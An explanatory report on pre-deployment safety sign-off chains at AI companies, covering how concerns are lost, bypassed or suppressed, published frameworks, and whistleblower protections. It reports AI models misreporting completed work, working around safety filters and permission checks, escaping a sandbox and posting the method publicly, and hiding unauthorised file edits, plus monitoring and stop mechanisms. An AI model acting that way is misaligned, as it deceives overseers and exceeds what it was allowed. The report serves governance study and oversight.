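# Multi-level sign-off and concern escalation in AI safety review before deployment

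## What a sign-off chain is and how a concern travels through it

A sign-off chain, or review chain, is the series of levels that safety evidence passes through before a company deploys an AI model. The people who ran the tests are at the bottom. Above them are usually a team lead, then a specialist safety group, then an executive who makes the decision, and in some companies a board committee that oversees it. The arrangement predates its use in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes general risk-management standards that require an organisation to record the results of a risk assessment, communicate them and review them at the appropriate levels. NASA put its space shuttle launches through several levels of review.

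### What the levels look at

Some of the evidence concerns the model's capability to do harm or help someone else do it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes its test results in documents called system cards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), the company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Other testers attack the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and look for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions.

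Another concern is how the model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, including whether it ignores explicit limits or claims to have finished work it has not done. Mythos 5.1 made such false claims less often than earlier Claude models. Anthropic still found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from internal use. The model sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorised.

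Little of this reaches an executive as a number that needs no interpretation. Anthropic acknowledged in its April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the model scored near the ceiling on many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely on trends and its staff's impressions. Behavioural tests are also less reliable because a model may notice that it is being tested. From the model's internal activity, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced the suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.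 Three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested that model before release. Staff at the bottom of the chain therefore produce interpretations as much as measurements, and they have to report their doubts along with the results.

### Why internal use is a decision too

External deployment means that customers or the public can use a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and concludes that governance of this step "appears absent". Anthropic previously let staff use a new version as soon as the tests run during training suggested that it was ready.

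The case for treating internal use as a separate decision is fairly strong. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company's staff typically work with its best model for weeks or months before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. During that time the model may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. Some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) groups the differences between internal and external use by how a company configures the system, who has access to it and what they use it for.

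Lawmakers have begun to treat extensive internal use of a model as a decision that calls for review. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers should also review whether their protections are adequate before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, but a company must follow the plan it publishes. The position in the European Union is less clear.

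Review may come even earlier, during training. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally that documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now. Ziosi and colleagues are wary of them because a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of and may therefore reassure people too much.

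### The vocabulary, and what a chain is for

A gate is a point in development that a model may not pass without a review. A sign-off is a named person's or body's recorded statement that the model meets a condition for going ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to deploy only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. This promise describes a gate, but an outsider cannot tell from it who would sign.

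A waiver is a company's record of its decision to go ahead even though a stated requirement is not met. It at least shows that somebody knew about the requirement and chose to set it aside.

The levels of a sign-off chain differ in power. An advisory body makes recommendations that the decision-maker may reject. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them. A level with a veto can stop a deployment even if every other level approves it.

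Someone who disagrees has two main tools and can use both. Escalation means taking a concern to a higher level or to a body outside the ordinary chain. Recorded dissent is a written objection that stays attached to the decision and that the decision-maker must answer. It is useful even to someone who expects to lose the argument, because it records what the decision-maker knew.

A sign-off chain divides the decision to deploy a model among several people rather than leaving it to one engineer, however capable. Hardly anyone can judge both a biology trial and a method of breaking out of a secured computer. People who have spent months building a model also want to see it in use, and a chain lets somebody else judge their work. Finally, a chain establishes who is responsible if the model later does harm, because a person or body has stated, on a known date and on known evidence, that it was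 ready.

### One concern, four levels

Suppose a company has trained a new coding model and wants its engineers to start using it. This example and its numbers are invented.

1. A tester runs 400 work sessions. In 12 of them the model reports that it ran checks which it never ran. Ten of those 12 come from the 40 longest sessions, the kind in which an engineer would leave the model alone for an afternoon. She writes three pages and attaches the logs.
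2. Her team lead has eleven such reports to fit into one presentation. He writes: "False reports of completed work in 3% of sessions. Fix in progress."
3. The safety group weighs that line against findings on biology, hacking and much else. It recommends internal use, on condition that an automatic monitor compares the model's claims with the logs.
4. The executive reads a one-page recommendation and signs. The board committee learns, in its next quarterly papers, that the model passed review.

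Nobody has lied, and the 3% figure is correct. But the rate is 25% in long sessions, which nobody watches, so the safety group has weighed a milder problem than the one the tester found. This is called loss, meaning that a concern becomes weaker as it moves up the chain.

Information can be lost again at each later handover. The safety group has to combine many separate risks into one judgement, and Ziosi and colleagues list information loss as a known difficulty of doing this. They add that companies' frameworks often don't state the criteria for this step, including whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a model. The executive's one page might then leave out the condition about the monitor, and the committee would read only "passed review", with no mention of the false reports.

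Loss is fairly well documented. The tester's three pages and the lead's one line both survive, so anyone who compares them can find the handover at which the 25% disappeared. But nobody has a reason to compare them, because every document is accurate and every signature is in place.

Suppose that the lead passes on the whole finding, but the safety group does not meet until Thursday and the engineers want the model on Monday. The executive might open access "for a trial", or the company might class the new model as a small update to one that the group has already cleared, so that no gate applies. Both are forms of bypass, in which the company skips the review. The second route is open even under formal rules. The EU requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to reassess them when their capabilities change materially, but, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes,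 the developers decide which changes are material.

A bypass leaves either a gap in the records or two dates in the wrong order, such as access on Monday and review on Thursday. An investigator with the access and review logs could prove it in minutes, but an outsider has neither. If the executive had signed a waiver instead, engineers would still have had the model on Monday, and the waiver would have recorded who made the decision and why.

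Suppression means that somebody who knows about the concern stops it or punishes the person who raised it. For example, the lead might tell the tester to take the long sessions out of her report, the executive might press the safety group to soften its recommendation before it becomes final, or the tester might be moved to another project. The official file may then show no sign of the concern, because a report with the bad result removed looks the same as a report on a model without the problem. Any remaining evidence is in drafts, private messages, personnel records and people's memories, and the company may dispute all of it.

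This makes it hard to tell whether a concern was suppressed or lost. Both can produce the same line about 3% on the same slide. They differ in what the lead intended, which a reader can't determine from the slide alone.

An executive can overrule the safety group without suppressing its concern. Suppose the group recommends waiting, and the executive reads the full finding, disagrees, writes down why and signs. The decision may be a bad one, but the group was advisory and its concern reached the person who had to decide, so none of the three failures has occurred. A headline about a company that released a model over its safety team's objections could describe either this situation or suppression.

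In any of these versions, the tester could escalate if she knows where to take her concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside AI companies go first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. It acknowledges that the external steps will be difficult to establish while such assessments are voluntary. Companies do not always specify even the internal steps. The developer with the unnamed "governance function" scored 0% for escalation procedures after incidents because its framework mentioned none.

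### A real review that resembled the invented one

In February 2026 Anthropic held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent (a program that acts on their computers and code). This was the company's first hold of this kind. A team from alignment (the study of whether a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend), interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the hold.

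The team found, much as the invented tester had, that the model tended to misrepresent its work by making up completed steps or knowingly submitting incorrect proofs. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester asked the model to break out of a secured test computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another, it edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history.

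Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally, and that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to come up in long sessions, which the automated tests simulate poorly. Few people had access during the review, so they tried few kinds of task, and the one-day limit led them to focus on obvious faults.

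The most serious problems never entered the chain because the tests at the bottom did not find them, so loss, bypass and suppression do not explain what happened. More levels of sign-off could not have made up for that. Anthropic still considered the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. Anthropic wrote this account itself and, in describing the procedure, did not name the people who made the recommendation or anyone who disagreed. Research leadership also made the final decision, so it is unclear whether the people who judged the model were separate from those who built it.

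### What kinds of evidence there are

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such chains work, but none settles the question alone. Published rules and laws set out what a company is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does. Theory can show how an extra level might help or harm, given assumptions about the people in it. Experiments test how people actually behave, though usually with lower stakes and with strangers in place of colleagues. Accident investigators in other industries have had the power to demand documents and testimony, so their reports trace concerns from level to level in more detail than any account of an AI company, but findings about rockets and aircraft may not apply to language models. Cases from AI companies are more relevant but much less detailed, since they rest largely on company statements, leaks and the accounts of former employees. Outside assessors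 see more than the public does, within limits that the company usually sets. Because the decisions are confidential and failures become public more often than successes, the known failures cannot show how often chains fail. When a chain works, the company may fix the model and release it a few weeks later without anyone outside hearing about the concern.

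## Who signs off on a model at AI companies, by their published rules

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangers they test for and explains how they decide whether a model is safe enough to use. These frameworks are the main public evidence of who signs off on a model. OpenAI is fairly specific about its procedure, but its descriptions in several documents do not quite match.

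### OpenAI's chain, step by step

OpenAI's main document is still the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping people with basic training make known biological weapons. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a danger with no real precedent.

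The chain has seven steps:

1. OpenAI decides whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model meant for external release, and also agents meant only for staff if they substantially advance what AI can do. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final determination.
2. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
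3. The SAG reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.
4. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It maps each way the harm could happen to the protections against it, with evidence that they work and an estimate of the remaining risk.
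5. The SAG recommends deployment, asks for further tests, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
6. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
7. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

In its framework, OpenAI does not specify who writes the two reports. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) assigned its Preparedness team to identify and quantify dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains. The dispute matters for sign-off because everyone higher up depends on these reports.

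In the invented example, a team lead reduced a tester's three pages to one line about a 3% failure rate. Two of OpenAI's rules could help prevent this. The Capabilities Report has to include any noteworthy observation that should affect how the SAG interprets the results, and the Safeguards Report should state the notable limitations of its own information. A 25% failure rate in long sessions is such an observation, but whoever compiles the report still has to recognise it as one.

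Her finding might also never enter the sign-off chain, because false reports of finished work are not one of the three tracked capabilities and would count mainly as evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's framework provides for a separate safeguards report on misalignment when a model can carry out long sequences of actions without direction and has reached High or Critical in a tracked category. For a model below High, the framework gives no particular reason to tell the SAG about the problem.

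### How much power the SAG has

The SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a model and on approving the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's leadership has the final say on deployment and can decide without the SAG's participation, because the company did not want the group to have "the ability to 'filibuster'". An executive who opened access to a model on Monday, before a SAG meeting on Thursday, might therefore be acting within the rules, although doing so at another company would bypass the review.

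Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, whom it may reappoint after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk. Though reasonable to ask of engineers, this means the advisers are expected to consider how their advice might harm the business before the CEO has weighed it.

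OpenAI keeps a record of the reports that go to the SAG and of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A tester who suspects that her finding was understated as it was passed up can therefore check what the SAG concluded, if the summary is detailed enough.

The framework only partly provides for recorded dissent. If the SAG advises against a release, its reasons are recorded. But OpenAI does not require the CEO to answer those reasons in writing, and it has no procedure for a SAG member who disagrees with the chair. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its reasoning for going ahead, but the list of things it will publish does not include the SAG's recommendation.

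Requirements for internal use are looser in some respects than those for external use. Once a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls to protect it, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. The rules are stricter for cybersecurity. At the High level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can hack might disable the monitoring that all the other safeguards depend on.

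OpenAI may also lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. This works rather like a standing waiver for a whole class of models. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, so it cannot relax the standard quietly.

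### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document is OpenAI's published plan under California's SB 53 and a public summary of the framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

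The new document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the older framework's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. But it applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

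It adds more to what OpenAI must document than to who must sign off. OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. This document draws on the SAG's recommendations and, where available, outside experts. Listing those conditions in advance is useful because, if one of them later occurs, staff can cite the company's own document instead of having to argue from scratch that the original approval no longer applies.

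For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, also oversees these risks. Both that board and the SSC receive material changes to the document for oversight, and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's legal department runs the update process, but the SAG and several executives can propose updates.

The document refers readers back to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment decisions. No court has yet publicly ruled on whether the SB 53 duty to follow a published plan extends to a procedure in a second document that the plan cites for "additional detail".

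### Three stages and the word "may"

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. To advance from one stage to the next, a model needs a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

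OpenAI requires tests before a model moves to internal use, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff test whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and whether monitors can reliably follow what it is doing. They also replay records of real work from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. For external release, OpenAI adds more tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use.

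That last requirement gives the people who sign off evidence that no laboratory test can supply. Weeks of internal use produce many of the long sessions that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview could not cover. But employees and the company's own systems are exposed to the model while the evidence accumulates, so the review before internal use has to be good enough to make that period safe.

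OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The 2025 appendix, by contrast, makes the SAG responsible for reviewing the reports and giving a recommendation for each deployment the framework covers. If "may" means that someone decides case by case whether to involve the SAG, then OpenAI has weakened the rule and given an important gatekeeping role to someone no document names.

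The November procedure covers many decisions that the older framework never sent to the SAG, such as letting a modest model out of its research sandbox. OpenAI may have meant that only some of these decisions go to the group. The 2025 appendix would then still apply to major launches. This milder reading seems more likely, since a blog post is an unusual place to repeal a formal procedure, but the wording supports either reading.

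The SAG also gained a new task. Under the disclosure policy described by 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can nominate a safety incident for publication, so staff can start the process without a manager's permission. If people disagree about whether to publish the incident, the SAG, which the company's leadership appoints, makes the final decision.

### Safety cases as a gate

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety documentation for training runs would add a checkpoint well before any deployment decision. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. It acknowledged that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers did not foresee.

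Part of this was in operation by November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs running on OpenAI's research computers. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run. When a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests are refused.

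This is a stronger gate than a signature on a form, because the check runs automatically whenever the model has to produce output. An engineer in a hurry cannot forget it, as they might forget to send a report to a committee. The software only enforces the approval, though, and Raj's account leaves out who approves a safety case and what makes one good enough. The November rule that every such job already has a safety case is also in some tension with the September description of safety cases as something to work towards. OpenAI probably uses the same term for documents of very different depth, since a full safety case takes a great deal of work to write and a research group may start many jobs in a day.

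### The rewrite that has not appeared

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in a document dating largely from 2023. OpenAI said its tighter standards were not solely a response to one of its unreleased models breaching another company's systems that summer.

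OpenAI's April 2025 text appears to remain in force. The company's *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the three-stage description of 18 November explains practice rather than replacing the text.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also set a rule that it would halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, the company's next major model, was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that two months later the company gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, another Critical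 model, which was built to find and exploit security flaws.

OpenAI has not necessarily broken its rule. It paused a good deal of work on Astra while it assessed the model, and its September announcement set out safeguards for critical capabilities, which arguably specifies the standard in a different document. But the framework was expected to set the standard first, and it did not. The SAG had to advise on the company's most dangerous class of model using a framework in which OpenAI had put off writing that standard. Readers who want to know what a Critical model must satisfy now have to piece it together from announcements about particular models.

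### Anthropic: from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic's sign-off process is in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy for managing catastrophic risk from its models. Version 2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, used capability thresholds much as OpenAI does. Once a model reached one, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards. Staff wrote a report on whether the model had reached a threshold and sent it to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two made the final determination. If they decided to go ahead, they first shared the decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint members of its board.

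This process differed from OpenAI's in two ways. Two people decided instead of one, and if both had to agree, each had a veto. The people above them also learned of the decision beforehand, along with the internal objections, while they could still act on it. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the Responsible Scaling Officer the person staff could anonymously notify of possible breaches, so an employee who thought an approval had broken the policy would have been reporting it to one of the two people who gave it. Anthropic has since widened its reporting channels.

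The thresholds became harder to use as the models improved. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The company said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided not to rely only on those judgements and wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

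Version 3, which took effect two weeks later, builds on that idea. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals. This is a considerable change for a review chain. People at the bottom of the chain can point to a threshold because crossing it triggers a known consequence. With a risk report, the people at the top have a fuller picture but must decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

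Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint about this from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin argues that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly steps it had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos. In April 2026, after readers had asked for clearer language, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. Any company has that freedom, and it does not replace an obligation. Someone inside Anthropic who wants a pause now has to persuade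 the leadership that one is wise, whereas before they might have shown that the policy required it.

Since version 3.2, also from April, the LTBT can request an outside review of a Risk Report, has to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings. The trustees can therefore veto a choice of reviewer, though they still can't veto a model. This power may matter more than it appears to, because a board or trust that only reads management's summary cannot easily tell when a concern has weakened on the way up, and an outside reviewer is one of the few people who can go back to the original evidence.

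The summaries that Anthropic published for versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* mention no change in who makes the final decision on a model. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate parts on procedures for Risk Reports, on how the company selects external reviewers, and on their timing and access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August includes a section on the review before internal deployment, which began in February as a one-day hold on a single model. The report also contains Claude's review of the company's argument about misalignment, but Claude has no formal role in the sign-off process and cannot stop a deployment.

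### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic credits its first RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Other companies followed, generally with less detail about decisions. The versions compared here are from February 2025 for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (separate from OpenAI's document of the same name) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and from August 2025 for xAI's Risk Management Framework.

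| Company | Who gives final approval | What that person or body works from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The CEO or a person the CEO designates | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report and the SAG's recommendation |
| Anthropic (RSP version 2) | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A capability report, with feedback from staff and sometimes outsiders |
| Google DeepMind | A "corporate governance body", with three internal councils as examples | A safety case for each dangerous capability level that the model has reached |
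| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Capability assessments from before and after safeguards, with a recommendation |
| Meta | A leadership team | An assessment of the remaining risk, which product or research teams and other reviewers have examined |
| xAI | Not clearly assigned; "risk owners" are responsible for reducing particular risks | Test results and the safeguards in place |

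Google DeepMind comes closest to a binding sign-off requirement, since a model cannot be generally released until the responsible body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended this kind of review to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. But the three councils are only examples of the responsible body, and an outsider could not tell which of them had approved a given model.

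At Microsoft, whoever writes the recommendation to executives must argue both that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Most of the other companies leave this requirement implicit. The same people therefore make the safety finding and the case for release in one document. This could be a strength if it forces them to state the trade-off openly, but it could also let a team that wants to launch its model lean on the benefits when the safety evidence is weak.

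OpenAI and Microsoft both let the decision-maker delegate, which is hard to avoid at companies that release models every few weeks. Even when the CEO is the official decision-maker, the person who signs off may be someone two levels down whose name the public never learns.

### What the scoring study measured

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares companies' safety policies more systematically. It graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The governance criteria include whether each risk has an owner, whether the company has rules for deciding to go ahead or stop, and whether it has procedures for escalating a concern after an incident.

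The twelve published frameworks scored between 8% and 35% overall. A company that adopted the best practice on each point from any of them would score 52%, so nearly half of what the assessors looked for appears in none of the frameworks. The developer that scored 0% for escalation after incidents had still promised a review of its safety case before deployment. This suggests that companies have thought more about approving a model than about what staff should do when something goes wrong afterwards.

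These percentages should be read with caution because the assessors could grade only what a company had written. A firm with good habits and a short document would score badly, and a firm could raise its score just by writing a better document. The criteria also come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers understand the hazards far better, so some of the missing practices may not yet be possible for AI. An explicit escalation procedure surely is possible, since it requires only a page of text and a few named people.

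### Does the chain need a veto?

Mowshowitz has objected that OpenAI's structure has no veto points, and the April 2025 framework largely supports his objection. The board can reverse a decision, which is a kind of veto, but the framework includes no waiting period before launch in which it could do so. Reversal after launch has limited value because withdrawing a model from the company's servers cannot take back instructions that users have already copied or undo attacks already carried out.

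The objection is weaker against OpenAI's present structure. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, they obtained a commitment that the SSC could require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. This gives the SSC a veto. The SSC is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, but its members are part-time directors who depend on others to tell them when there is a reason to halt a release. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports, but does not require the CEO to tell it that the SAG has advised against a release.

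There is still a reasonable case for one accountable decision-maker. If five people must each approve a model, nobody is clearly to blame when it does harm, and each may check less carefully because they assume the others have checked. People can also use a veto for reasons other than safety, such as a rivalry between departments. And some safety decisions are urgent. OpenAI has a fast track for the SAG to process reports of severe risks that develop suddenly. If the CEO had to wait for every level to agree in such a case, a dangerous model might be left running.

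These arguments don't justify everything OpenAI's rule allows. An advisory group could filibuster a launch by failing to meet, but a deadline would solve this. For example, leadership could be allowed to go ahead if the SAG has not answered within five working days. Urgency is a reason to let one person stop a model quickly, but it is seldom a reason to let one person release it. A company could give several people the power to halt a release and still hold one person accountable for each decision to proceed.

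A smaller reform might achieve much of the same. The CEO would keep the final decision, but whenever the SAG advised against deployment, the CEO would have to respond in writing, and the SSC would receive both the advice and the response before launch. Nobody below the board would gain a veto, but the SSC would learn of any decision to overrule the SAG while it could still halt the release. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy contained part of this idea, since the board and the trust received the feedback along with the decision.

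### Whether companies follow their own rules

A company's framework shows only what it has promised to do, and there is little public evidence about whether it has kept those promises.

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its RSP in October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and listed several shortfalls. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have understated the danger. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

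Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, and its reason for the longer interval is plausible. But the episode shows how much discretion a company has when it writes the rule, breaks it, judges how serious the breach was and then changes the rule. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered a three-day delay. The failures Anthropic listed concern testing, the lowest level of the sign-off chain. Its review does not cover whether the right people saw the results in time or whether anybody objected.

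Outside scrutiny is growing, but mostly of the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four organisations deep access to its internal systems. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. As ITPro describes them, none of these assignments involves checking whether the SAG received its reports on time or how often leadership rejected its advice.

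The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To test that claim, a court can demand records showing when the SAG received each report, what it recommended, and when and why the subsequent decision was made. OpenAI says it documents the SAG's reasoning for every case. In a system card, the public normally sees the test results and the company's explanation for going ahead, which would read much the same whether the SAG had recommended the release or advised against it.

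## Channels and legal protections for staff who raise concerns

A court can demand a company's records only after someone has sued. Until then, mostly the company's own staff know that a concern was lost or a review skipped. A tester whose finding was understated as it passed up the company can go back to her manager. If that fails, she can report to a designated company officer, often anonymously. She can also try to contact the board, a regulator or a journalist. AI companies tend to encourage internal reports and discourage leaks to the press, and the law protects her when she uses some of these channels but not others.

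### The dispute of 2024

Much of the current system of channels and protections goes back to a dispute at OpenAI over what departing staff could say. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

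In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* lists among their demands an anonymous channel to the board and to regulators, and an end to retaliation against people who go public. The following month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine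 whether OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were legal.

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy that October. It was the first frontier AI company to do so, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI) *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI is a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish these policies.

### OpenAI's route through Compliance

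OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on 12 January, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This category covers the invented tester's finding about false reports of completed work, which might never have reached the SAG under the Preparedness Framework.

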